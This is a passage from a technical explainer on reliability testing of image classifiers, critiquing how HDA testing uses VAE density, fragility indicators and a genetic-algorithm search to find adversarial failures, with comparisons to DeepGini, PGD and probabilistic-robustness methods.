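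HDA testing uses real images as seeds, so no seed is an image that never occurs, but the selection can still be too narrow. If the latent vectors followed an eight-dimensional standard Gaussian, a tester who ranked seeds by density alone would begin with the 0.18 percent of inputs nearest the centre. Even if the network failed on all of them, they would add only 0.0018 to λ.

Weighting by density can also count the profile twice. For image datasets, Dong and colleagues randomly sample from the norm balls around the collected data points, then weight each ball's result by its density. But if the data follow the profile, common inputs already appear more often among the balls. Suppose two regions of equal size receive 80 and 20 percent of use. A plain average over the data weights them correctly, but also multiplying by density changes the weights to about 94 and 6 percent.

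Density depends on the encoder too. If a second encoder spread the barred sevens over twice the distance in each of eight dimensions, their density would fall by a factor of 256, even though customers wrote them just as often. So two testers who train different VAEs on the same images may disagree about which seeds lie in dense regions.

Generative models that assign a density, or likelihood, to whole images have similar, well-documented problems. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, discuss a model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 that gives higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to its training images, although its samples never look like house numbers. A model of Fashion-MNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one. They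 attribute this to the same gap between density and probability as in the Gaussian.

VAEs also have this problem. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) links its extent to the choice of prior, the target distribution for the latent vectors. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is especially likely when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

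Diffusion models behave in much the same way. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered them towards their densest regions and got blurry images and cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. When they blurred photographs of faces, the likelihood always rose. Across 1,344 of these images, likelihood had a 97 percent correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its compressed file size.

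These experiments measured density over whole images, while HDA testing measures it over latent vectors with 4 to 32 dimensions, so the effect of dimension should be weaker. But the encoder creates a different risk, because it assigns any image, even a blank form or a letter, a latent vector that may be among those of ordinary digits.

### Usage logs, simulation and drift

Real inputs are a better basis for the profile than a balanced training set, and estimating their density does not require labels. Zhao and colleagues suggest building an operational dataset from records of earlier applications and from simulations, scaled with experts' help. The bank could use last year's payment forms without having anyone label them.

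Zhao, writing about language models, warns that deployment logs may contain few examples of important groups of tasks, that privacy limits which data developers can use, and that the recorded feedback may be selective. If one digit in 100,000 is light on dark paper, a log of a million digits will contain about ten such digits, too few to show which variations among them are common. If the bank keeps only the images that a clerk had to correct, its log will overstate how often customers write illegibly.

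Simulation can supply inputs before a system enters service. Dong and colleagues trained an object detector for an underwater vehicle on images from a large simulated pool, and ran test missions in a simulated wave tank with six objects. They added random disturbances, so the images differed between missions. A VAE reduced each image from 196,608 numbers to eight, keeping the main features of the objects but blurring the background. The resulting density reflects the routes, objects and disturbances the designers chose, so it matches real use only as well as those choices do.

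After deployment, the profile may drift. If the bank expands into the country where barred sevens are four times as common, tests chosen using the old density will include too few of them. Zhao and colleagues propose updating the estimate from incoming data and using a change-point detector, a statistical method that signals when recent inputs no longer follow the earlier pattern. An estimate based only on recent inputs adapts quickly but draws on few examples of rare inputs.

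Updating the density leaves the encoder unchanged, so the encoder may compress a new style of digit badly because its training data did not include that style. Retraining the encoder can fix this, but it also changes the latent space, so the testers must recompute the density of every seed and cannot compare the new values with the old.

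## Choosing test seeds that are common and fragile

The density measures how common an input is, but not whether there are failures near it. So in the second stage of HDA testing, Huang and colleagues also predict how fragile each candidate seed is.

Ideally they would use each norm ball's local failure probability, the f in the formula for λ. They call the obstacle a paradox. Measuring a ball's local robustness means sampling inputs from it and checking for failures, which uses up the budget meant for testing. If one input in 10,000 fails, a tester needs about 10,000 random samples to see one failure. For 10,000 candidate seeds, that is about 100 million runs of the network before testing begins.

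To avoid searching the ball around each seed, they use a fragility indicator, a score of the seed that takes little compute and predicts low local robustness. They propose two such indicators.

### The gradient and the output distance

For an image x with true label y, let oᵢ(x) be the probability that the network gives to class i. The loss is the gap between the most probable wrong class and the correct one:

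J(x) = max over i ≠ y of [oᵢ(x) − o_y(x)]

J is negative while the network is right and positive once it is wrong. The gradient indicator is

S_grad(x) = ‖∇J(x)‖∞

which is the fastest rate at which J changes with the brightness of any single pixel. If it is large, a small change to the image may be enough to make J positive.

The other indicator is a distance between outputs:

S_sep(x) = min over images x̂ of another class of ‖o(x) − o(x̂)‖∞

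To estimate how fragile a seed is, the tester compares the network's output for the seed with its output for every available image of another class. The distance between two outputs is the largest difference in any class probability, and the fragility indicator is the smallest of these distances. Suppose the digit reader gives an untidy 7 the probabilities 0.55 for 7, 0.40 for 1 and 0.05 for 2, and gives an image of a 1 the probabilities 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05 in the same order. The distance is 0.20. A neat 7 with 0.99 for 7 and 0.01 for 1 is 0.64 away from the same image, so the untidy 7 is probably the more fragile seed.

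The gradient requires access to the network's weights, while the output distance requires only the network's output probabilities and some labelled images. A fragile seed has a large gradient but a small output distance, so testers must invert the distance before using it to rank seeds.

Both scores can mislead. The gradient indicator uses only the most sensitive pixel, although every pixel in a norm ball may change at once. Suppose every pixel in one 784-pixel image has a gradient of 0.01, while in another image one pixel has a gradient of 1 and the rest have none. With a radius of 0.1, J can rise by roughly 0.78 in the first ball and 0.1 in the second, yet the second image scores 100 times higher. Mislabelled or misclassified images can distort the output distance. If the network confidently classifies a 1 as a 7, its output for that image will be close to its output for every neat 7, and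 all those 7s will appear fragile unless the testers remove the misclassified image first.

Huang and colleagues checked the indicators on 1,000 randomly chosen balls from each of their five image datasets. They statistically estimated the share of each ball that fails, then compared its logarithm with that of each indicator. The correlations ranged in absolute value from 0.60 to 0.75 for the gradient and from 0.56 to 0.79 for the output distance. The gradient did significantly better on MNIST, and the output distance on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They used the output distance in their later experiments.

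Correlations of this size are useful for picking out a group of fragile seeds, but predictions for any one seed still have large errors. At a correlation of 0.7, the errors of the best straight-line prediction have a standard deviation about 71 percent as large as the original. If the natural logarithm of the failing share varies between balls with a standard deviation of 10, a typical error is about 7, so the predicted failure probability is off by a factor of more than 1,000. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because the tool stops at a logarithm of −70 and treats all balls below that value alike.

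### Ranking by the product

Testers calculate the density and one indicator for every image in the test set and put both on the same scale. They multiply the two, rank the images by the product and keep the top k, where k depends on the budget. The product has the same form as one term of the formula for λ, with density in place of the probability of a region and the indicator in place of its local failure probability.

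Huang and colleagues do not specify how to invert the output distance, though the choice can change the ranking. Suppose image A has a density of 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, and image B has a density of 0.5 and a distance of 0.2. Dividing density by distance gives 5 for A and 2.5 for B, so A, the more fragile image, ranks first. Multiplying density by one minus the distance gives 0.098 for A and 0.40 for B, so B, the more common image, ranks first.

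The more serious problem is that an indicator on a scale from 0 to 1 does not preserve the size of differences in failure probability. Here are three invented seeds, with balls of equal volume so that density can stand for probability:

| Seed | Density | Indicator | Product | True local failure probability | Density × true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
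| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The product ranks B first and C last, although C contributes 200 times as much to unreliability as B and about 11,000 times as much as A. The indicator ranks the three seeds in the correct order of fragility, but it rises by a factor of only 1.6 from B to C, while the true failure probability rises by a factor of 2,000. The tenfold drop in density from B to C therefore outweighs the rise in the indicator and puts C below B.

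Testers could reduce this error by measuring the local robustness of a small sample of balls, using the results to convert the indicator into an estimated failure probability, and multiplying the density by that estimate. The conversion would use some of the budget, and given the correlations above, its estimates for single seeds would still be rough, but a seed like C could then rank first.

Density also determines how many tests each chosen seed receives. If the testers can afford M tests in total, seed *i* receives

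mᵢ = M pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

where pᵢ is its density and n is the number of chosen seeds. With 1,450 tests and all three seeds, A gets 900, B gets 500 and C gets 50. If the tests were random samples from the balls, the 900 tests around A would have less than one chance in 1,000 of finding a failure, while the 50 around C would find about ten. HDA testing uses a directed search, so its chances would be better than these, but the allocation still favours A. With k = 2, C would get no tests at all.

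### DeepGini and surprise adequacy

DeepGini and surprise adequacy are two established ways to choose test inputs. DeepGini measures the uncertainty of a network's prediction by subtracting the sum of the squared class probabilities from one. Class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a score of about 0.04, and an even split between two classes gives 0.5. Testers label the highest-scoring inputs first, because the network is most likely to have misclassified them.

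Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's internal response to an input differs from its responses to the training data. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) gives formulas for several versions. Likelihood-based surprise is the negative logarithm of a kernel density estimate, so testers who use it put inputs from sparse regions first. HDA testing also uses kernel density estimation, but to find inputs in dense regions. Distance-based surprise (DSA) is the distance from an input to the nearest training example of its predicted class, divided by the distance from that example to the nearest training example of another class.

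Huang and colleagues selected 100 seeds with each method, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The last two columns show the logarithm of the share of a ball that fails, so values closer to zero mean more fragile seeds.

| Dataset | Density, random | Density, DeepGini | Density, DSA | Density, HDA | Log failing share, random | Log failing share, HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0034 | 0.0018 | 0.0016 | 0.0293 | −64.7 | −22.1 |
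| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0033 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0226 | −15.0 | −1.2 |
| SVHN | 0.0032 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0132 | −53.3 | −8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0397 | −13.8 | −2.5 |
| CelebA | 0.0034 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0118 | −17.7 | −1.6 |

The HDA seeds are 3.5 to 12 times as dense as random ones, which is expected because the method selects partly for density. The result for fragility is more informative because the testers chose seeds using an indicator that takes little compute, then measured robustness separately. If the logarithms are natural, the typical failing share on CIFAR-10 rises from about one in a million to 8 percent.

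On MNIST, however, the typical failing share among the selected seeds is still only about one in four billion. Yet HDA's local search found adversarial examples for 68 percent of these seeds, compared with 21 percent of random seeds. A directed search can evidently find failures in balls where random noise would almost never produce one. Repairing such a ball would barely change λ. The typical share is an average of logarithms, though, so a few balls with much larger failing shares could account for almost all of the failure probability. Those balls would be the ones worth finding, but neither the average nor the count of successful searches identifies them.

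The selected seeds also helped other search methods on MNIST. Success rates rose from 42 to 79 percent for a gradient-based attack and from 0.02 to 3 percent for a coverage-guided search. On the other four collections, the gradient-based attack already succeeded for at least 95 percent of random seeds, so better seeds could raise its success rate only slightly.

DeepGini and DSA chose seeds in sparser regions than random selection did, and their seeds were about as robust as random ones. Huang and colleagues explain the low density by noting that inputs likely to be misclassified usually lie outside the distribution. This doesn't explain why the seeds weren't more fragile. DeepGini selects inputs whose classification is uncertain, and these should be close to a decision boundary, where small changes can alter the answer, so one would expect them to be fragile.

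The comparison also judges these methods on a task they weren't designed for. Testers use DeepGini to find images that the network already misclassifies, not adversarial examples near images it classifies correctly. Ordinary misclassifications can matter more to users. The CIFAR-10 networks in this experiment misclassified about 12 percent of the unaltered test images. If those images were representative of use, λ would be about 0.12 even without added noise.

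### Crowding at the top of the list

Taking the top k seeds can use the whole budget on one kind of input. Suppose the bank has 10,000 test images, including 4,000 plain zeros with a density of 0.8 and 300 barred sevens with a density of 0.1. The indicator cannot exceed 1, so the product of density and indicator is at most 0.1 for any barred seven. Every zero with an indicator above 0.125 ranks ahead of all of them. If 1,000 zeros meet that condition, a tester with a budget of 1,000 seeds will not search around any barred sevens. Even a perfect repair of the zeros would then leave the barred sevens' share of λ, 0.003 in the earlier example, unchanged.

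Vekariya and colleagues provide some evidence on crowding from fuzzing experiments, in which a program repeatedly alters seeds and keeps the alterations that reveal new behaviour. They measured the share of initial seeds from which each strategy produced at least one failure. TensorFuzz, which favours recently altered images, averaged only 7 percent. DeepHunter, which lowers an image's chance of selection each time it is used, reached 65 percent. Equalized Sampling, their own method, which limits how often the fuzzer may alter the descendants of one initial seed, reached 78 percent.

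They then retrained the networks on the failures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy on new altered images rose by 84 percentage points with Equalized Sampling, 77 with DeepHunter and 24 with TensorFuzz. Accuracy on the original test images fell by 43 points with TensorFuzz and rose by 3 with Equalized Sampling. TensorFuzz clusters its tests for a different reason than ranking by density does, so the effect may differ in size when seeds are ranked by density. Still, the results suggest that a large set of failures from a few seeds makes poor training data.

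A simple remedy would be to set a quota of seeds for each class or cluster in the latent space. Another is to draw seeds at random, with higher-scoring seeds more likely to be chosen, as Zhao and colleagues had planned in their 2021 proposal.

Random sampling also lets testers estimate λ from the same tests if they know each input's chance of selection and correct for it, as a later section explains. Top-k selection never picks the lower-ranked images, so its results contain no information about them. Testers who find failures around 68 of the 100 highest-ranked seeds therefore can't tell from that result how often the network fails in use.

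In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a selected set of inputs can misrepresent the full pool. They compared 15 selection methods on images, film reviews and Android apps, with budgets of 50 to 200 inputs. On the classification tasks, a network's accuracy on the inputs chosen by DSA differed from its accuracy on the full pool by 73 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for a random selection.

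### Selection methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on choosing seeds and ordering tests still mostly looks for failures or new network behaviour, wherever they occur. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes seed selection strategies that aim for greater coverage, error detection or robustness. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the fuzzer selects seeds in proportion to their "energy", which grows when a seed increases coverage or leads to a violation. A seed that users would almost never send can therefore receive most of the testing budget.

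*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses density, but it ranks unusual inputs higher, whereas HDA testing favours common ones. It scores each input partly by how strongly another class competes with the predicted one, and partly by the reciprocal of the input's density within the predicted class. In most of the experiments, competition between classes has a weight of 0.8 and unusualness a weight of 0.2.

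They scored each test order by how early the misclassified inputs appeared, with a random order scoring about 50. Across 18 combinations of dataset and test condition, their method came first in 14 and second in the other four. Its lead over DeepGini on unaltered images was small, for example 78.8 against 77.2 on CIFAR-10. Combining the two scores gave the best results, which suggests that unusual inputs fail somewhat more often than the competition between classes alone would predict. Multiplying by density, as HDA testing does, would move those inputs down the list, which makes sense only if they are rare in use, not just in the training data.

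Surprise-based orderings scored only slightly above 50 in most of these experiments, while Zhang and colleagues found that DSA exposed the most misclassifications. The results probably differ because the two groups used the scores differently. Li and colleagues arranged inputs to cover many levels of surprise, whereas Zhang and colleagues took the most surprising inputs first.

Li and colleagues count every misclassified input equally. This would reflect reliability only if their pools of inputs were random samples of real use, but the pools are standard test sets, artificially corrupted copies of those sets, and mixtures in which half the inputs are adversarial.

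Some of the 15 methods that Zhang and colleagues compared try to match the distribution of the pool, but their purpose is to estimate accuracy. HDA testing attempts to multiply a seed's fragility by its probability in use, which none of the recent methods described here does.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the networks on the selected inputs and measured the change in accuracy on the rest of the pool. In the classification tasks, with an average budget of 125 inputs, DSA found 105 misclassified inputs on average and DeepGini found 59. But retraining on the DSA selection lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 percentage points, while retraining on the DeepGini selection raised it by 3.59. This measure somewhat disadvantages methods that find most of the failures, because they leave fewer in the pool for the retrained network to correct. That cannot explain the results for malware detection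 in Android apps from 2018 and 2019, where retraining on the DSA selection lowered accuracy by 23 and 28 points. Retraining on randomly chosen apps raised accuracy by a little over half a point in both years, although the random selections contained only about three and five misclassified apps on average.

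## Searching for a failure close to a seed

The third stage of HDA testing searches the norm ball around each selected seed for images that the network gets wrong. Huang and colleagues also want these images to look as much like the seed as possible. For a seed x, the search therefore tries to find an image x′ that maximises

J(x′) + α · Q(x, x′)

without changing any pixel by more than r. J is the loss behind the gradient indicator, and a positive value means a failure. Q measures how closely x′ resembles x, and α sets how much resemblance counts against loss.

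### How large the ball can be

The radius r has to be small enough that the seed's label is still correct for every image in the ball. Huang and colleagues base it on class separation, the smallest distance between two images with different labels. They use a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN and CIFAR-10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports separations of 0.737 on MNIST, 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and, after removing three duplicate or very noisy images, 0.094 on SVHN. Balls of radius r around images of different classes cannot overlap if r is less than half the separation. Half the separation is 3.7 times HDA's radius on MNIST, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 times on SVHN. The paper's figure of three to seven times the usual radius refers to the whole separation, not half of it.

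These measurements cover only collected images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that the property shows only whether a sample of another class lies within the radius. This limitation may affect HDA testing more than random testing, because HDA's fragility indicator favours untidy digits. If a person could already read the seed as either a 7 or a 1, even a faint perturbation might change its true label.

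The separation is large partly because the distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. If one pixel is black in one image and white in the other, the images are 1 apart. Shifting a 7 by two pixels has the same effect, so the shifted 7 lies far outside the ball around the original. A 7 also lies outside the ball if a scanner has darkened every pixel by 0.15. The search can therefore find only failures that faint changes cause.

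Class separation doesn't show which radius is most useful, either. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best training radius for CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the radius suggested by class separation, but for two-dimensional data it was about twice the suggested radius.

### Measures of resemblance

Huang and colleagues tried three versions of Q. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change per pixel. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

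PSNR = 20 log₁₀(MAX / √MSE)

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. If every pixel changes by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 decibels. If every pixel changes by 0.03, the MSE falls to 0.0009 and the PSNR rises to about 30. The structural similarity index (SSIM) combines comparisons of average brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical images. Its designers wanted it to reflect how sensitive people are to edges and textures.

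Huang and colleagues judged the results by the Fréchet distance between the set of seeds and the set of failures. When the search maximised J alone, this distance was 1.19 on MNIST and 96 on CIFAR-10. Adding MSE reduced it to 0.67 and 66. PSNR, which ranks images in the same order as MSE, did about as well, while SSIM helped less. The later experiments use MSE with α = 1.

The effect of α = 1 may differ between networks. Huang and colleagues define J using class probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, yet the failures their search finds have an average J of 1.6 on MNIST and 33 on CIFAR-10. These values presumably come from the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities. Unless the code rescales them, resemblance influences the search much less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

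### The two-step genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the best. For one seed, HDA's version works like this:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the seed and add random noise between −r and r to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the network on the whole population and calculate J and J + αQ for each image.
3. Choose parents. If the network still classifies most of the population correctly, choose by J alone. If most of the images fail, choose by J + αQ.
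4. Pair the parents and swap a random half of their pixels to make two children (crossover). Then randomly alter some of the children's pixels, staying inside the ball (mutation).
5. Combine parents and children into the next population and return to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds, or earlier if the best J + αQ no longer improves, and keep the m images that score highest on it.

An image's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so images scoring 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 have chances of 10, 30 and 60 percent. This works only for positive scores. At the start, J is usually negative for every image, and dividing each score by the negative total would give the highest chance to the images furthest from failure. The code must therefore shift the scores first, though the published algorithm omits this step.

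Crossover always produces a child inside the ball, because each of the child's pixels comes from one of its parents, and both parents' pixels are within r of the seed's.

Huang and colleagues use two scores because images that resemble the seed more closely tend to have lower loss. Suppose the network narrowly misclassifies image A, with J = 0.1 and Q = 0.5, and image B is almost a copy of the seed, with J = −0.3 and Q = 0.95. At α = 0.5, A scores 0.35 and B about 0.18, so A is more likely to become a parent. At α = 2, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.6, so an ordinary genetic algorithm that always used the combined score would breed near-copies of the seed, which the network classifies correctly.

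In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the share of failing images under the ordinary algorithm dropped sharply to zero as α grew, while the two-step version kept it at about 0.6. The switching rule probably explains the 0.6. Once most images fail, the two-step version selects by J + αQ, which favours resemblance to the seed, and the failing share declines. When the share falls below half, the algorithm switches back to J alone and the share recovers.

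The first failure usually appeared within 200 rounds. A larger α then produced failures that were harder to see but had a smaller J, which means the network was less confident in its wrong answer.

### The effect of the seeds and the effect of the search

Huang and colleagues compared their search with two others, using both random and selected seeds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack that changes the image in small steps along the gradient of the loss and returns it to the ball whenever it leaves. Coverage-guided testing adds random noise and tries to activate neurons that earlier tests did not. The results for MNIST were:

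| Search | Seeds | Seeds with a failure | Fréchet distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Random | 42% | 0.705 | 0.04 |
| PGD | Selected | 79% | 0.696 | 0.03 |
| Coverage-guided | Random | 0.02% | 0.802 | 249 |
| Coverage-guided | Selected | 3% | 0.804 | 81 |
| HDA | Random | 21% | 0.094 | 74 |
| HDA | Selected | 68% | 0.042 | 204 |

In the usual comparison, PGD starts from random seeds and scores 42 percent, while HDA testing starts from selected seeds and scores 68 percent. That advantage comes entirely from the seeds. With the same seeds, HDA's genetic algorithm finds fewer failures than PGD, by 21 percentage points on random seeds and 11 on selected ones.

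PGD may even have been at a disadvantage, because its ten steps of 2/255 add up to only 0.078. Unless it started from a random point, it could not reach the edge of a ball with radius 0.1. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, found failures for 79 percent of MNIST seeds without HDA's selection.

The genetic algorithm produces failures that look much more like their seeds than PGD's do. With selected seeds, its Fréchet distance is about a seventeenth of PGD's on MNIST, and 66 compared with PGD's 99 on CIFAR-10. It also needs only the network's outputs, so testers can use it without seeing the weights.

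With 1,000 images and up to 500 rounds, one search by the genetic algorithm can run the network about half a million times. A search takes 204 seconds on MNIST, long enough for PGD to search more than 6,000 balls. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the genetic algorithm takes 709 seconds and PGD takes 10. A tester with access to the weights could add MSE to PGD's objective, because MSE has a gradient too. Huang and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear whether the close resemblance requires a genetic algorithm.

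Coverage-guided testing did worst, although it activated about 98 percent of the neurons on MNIST. Neuron activation is evidently a poor predictor of whether the network will fail.

HDA's lead looks larger on networks that have had adversarial training, in which developers train a network on failures that an attack finds near the training images:

| Dataset | PGD | AutoAttack | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|
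| MNIST | 1% | 5% | 37% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 27% | 90% |
| SVHN | 51% | 51% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46% | 42% | 87% |
| CelebA | 37% | 41% | 97% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training affects their method less than it affects the attacks. But the densities they report show that the seeds differ here too. On MNIST, the attacks' test images have an average density of about 0.004, close to that of random seeds, while HDA's have 0.021. In ordinary networks, the genetic algorithm was weaker than PGD on the same seeds, so most of its lead here probably comes from choosing fragile seeds. Running PGD from the selected seeds on these networks would test this.

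### Whether such failures would occur in use

HDA testing uses resemblance as a stand-in for local probability, which Zhao and colleagues had called a "fallback solution" in their 2021 proposal.

If a sensor adds independent Gaussian noise with spread σ to each of n pixels, the logarithm of the density of an altered image is a constant minus n · MSE / (2σ²), so images that resemble the seed more closely have a higher density. However, the density is highest at the seed, where the MSE is zero, while almost every image the sensor produces has an MSE close to σ². The ball's failure probability depends on how many of those images fail, which cannot be determined from the density at one failing image.

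A simplified network shows how much more a directed search can raise J than random noise can. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose J rises or falls by one unit for each unit increase in any of them. A search that moves every number by 0.03 in the direction that raises J increases it by 3,072 × 0.03, or about 92 units. The effects of random noise between −0.03 and 0.03 mostly cancel out, so the resulting change in J has a standard deviation of only 0.96 units.

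If a tenth of the optimised change is enough to cause a failure, the search will find the failure easily, and no one will see the change to the image. But to cause the same failure, random noise would have to produce an effect 9.6 standard deviations from its mean, which happens in fewer than one in 10²⁰ images. Real networks are not this simple, but a similar gap would explain why the search so often succeeded on MNIST in balls where random noise almost never causes a failure.

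### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is local robustness measured under a specified distribution of random perturbations. The formula for λ requires this distribution to match the noise encountered in operation.

Simple random sampling can estimate the probability of failure near a seed when failures are fairly common. For rare failures, Zhao describes adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones. For example, the estimator finds the 10 percent of noisy images with the highest J, generates more images at or above that level, finds the top 10 percent of those, and continues until J is positive. If that takes nine stages, the failure probability is about one in a billion, and the estimator has found it without drawing a billion samples. Huang and colleagues used such an estimator to measure the robustness of their seeds.

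*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) compared training methods by the worst-case and probabilistic robustness of 229 networks. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD found a failure near every image. Yet 97.6 percent of the network's correct predictions stayed correct under uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, the radius HDA testing uses.

They also found that adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness, usually more than methods designed for that purpose. Their figures exclude images that the network misclassifies without any noise. Users experience those failures too, so the following table multiplies each result for random noise by the network's accuracy on unaltered images:

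| Training | No noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 49.5% |

The adversarially trained network fails on 16.5 percent of images with faint noise, more than twice as many as the normally trained one, but it is the best of the three with heavy noise. Which network is most reliable therefore depends on how much noise occurs in use, and can't be determined from success against PGD alone.

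Testers rarely know the noise distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* by training a second model to generate noise that makes a fixed classifier fail as often as possible. The generator draws from a mixture of Gaussians at low resolution and enlarges the result, so the noise is smooth. In some versions the noise depends on the image, the label or both.

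On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, about 0.03, a classifier kept 99.3 percent of its correct predictions under uniform noise, between 86.5 and 95.0 percent under the learned noise, and 6.3 percent under PGD. Replacing uniform noise with the most harmful learned version raises the failure probability about nineteenfold, from 0.7 to 13.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues prove that the result under the worst noise distribution lies between the worst-case result and the result under any fixed kind of noise. If every distribution is allowed, including one that always produces the same perturbation, the result equals the worst case. The estimate is therefore informative only if the testers can justify excluding some distributions.

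The trained generators did not reliably find the worst noise either. The worst image-dependent noise should do at least as much damage as the worst independent noise, because independent noise is a special case of it. Yet the classifier kept 95.0 percent of its correct predictions under the image-dependent noise and only 91.1 percent under the independent noise. These estimates are more cautious than those from uniform noise, but they are not guaranteed lower limits.

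The bank could avoid some of this guesswork by scanning the same forms many times and recording how the images differ.

### Blur, fog and darkness

Many common variations are easy to see. A scanner may blur a digit or darken it by more than 0.1, and fog may obscure a camera's view. Such images lie outside the balls HDA searches, and the resemblance term would penalize them even if they were inside.

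*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests combinations of visible changes. For a digit classifier, the changes were brightness, zoom and motion blur, each at six levels from none to severe, which makes 216 combinations. The tool runs the 91 combinations with at most two of the changes, then trains a simple model on the results to predict the other 125. Across five tasks, the tool needed 60 to 80 percent fewer runs of the tested model. Its predictions for groups of combinations were mostly close, though the error reached 11 percentage points where all three changes were strong.

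The overall score gives each combination equal weight. An operational profile would weight each one by how often it occurs. Suppose 95 percent of the bank's scans are clean, and the reader fails on 0.7 percent of those. Another 4.9 percent are slightly blurred, and it fails on 2 percent of those. The remaining 0.1 percent are both dark and badly blurred, and it fails on 60 percent of those. The plain average of the three failure rates is 21 percent, but the failure probability per input is 0.8 percent. Testers could calculate that probability from TestifAI's results if they knew how often each combination occurs.

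Artificial versions of natural conditions may also differ from the real ones. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene on both artificially altered images and photographs taken in bad conditions. Models' average performance over all 15 artificial changes had a correlation of 0.76 with their performance on the real photographs. The correlation was 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

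Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable proxy for comparing models. The average correlation supports this, but the correlations for fog and night are too weak for artificial changes to replace real photographs of those conditions. A correlation also shows only whether the same models do well on both sets of images, so even the snow result does not show how often a model would fail in real snow.

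## Generating and filtering tests with generative models

HDA testing uses its VAE only to score existing images. Each test differs from a real image by at most a faint pixel change, so the method cannot produce a 7 with a slant or stroke that is missing from the collection.

Other researchers use the generative model more heavily, in one of two ways. Filtering methods generate tests by search and reject or penalise those that are unlikely under the model. Berend and colleagues (2020) and Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) worked on such methods. Latent methods generate tests with the model itself, by choosing points in its latent space and decoding them into images.

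### Rejecting images that a VAE rebuilds badly

A variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs an image well if the image resembles its training data, and usually less well otherwise. Riccio and Tonella (2022) explain in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that Dola's filter relies on this difference. The testers train a VAE on the same images as the classifier. For each pixel, the VAE's decoder returns an average and a spread instead of a single value. The filter computes a fidelity score, which drops as the reconstruction error and the spread increase, and classifies an image as valid if its score is above a threshold.

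To set the threshold, the testers need a second collection that clearly doesn't belong to the task. For handwritten digits, Dola used the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. The testers try several thresholds and keep the one with the highest F-measure, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of accepted images that are digits and the share of digits that the filter accepts. Suppose one threshold accepts 95 of 100 digits and 5 of 100 clothing images. Both shares are 0.95, so the F-measure is 0.95. A looser threshold that accepts 99 digits and 20 clothing images has shares of 0.83 and 0.99. Its F-measure is 0.90, so the testers would keep the stricter threshold.

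The validator can also guide the search. Huang and colleagues ran Dola's released code with ten gradient steps and a setting that balances two goals, which are presumably to cause a failure and to keep fidelity high.

SelfOracle, a similar validator first built for self-driving cars, needs no second collection. It fits a curve to the reconstruction errors of the training images and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them would fail. If that share is 0.01 percent, it accepts 99.99 percent of the training images.

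With either threshold, the filter only accepts or rejects each test. The bank's plain zeros and barred sevens would both pass, although one is more than ten times as common as the other.

### Searching the latent space

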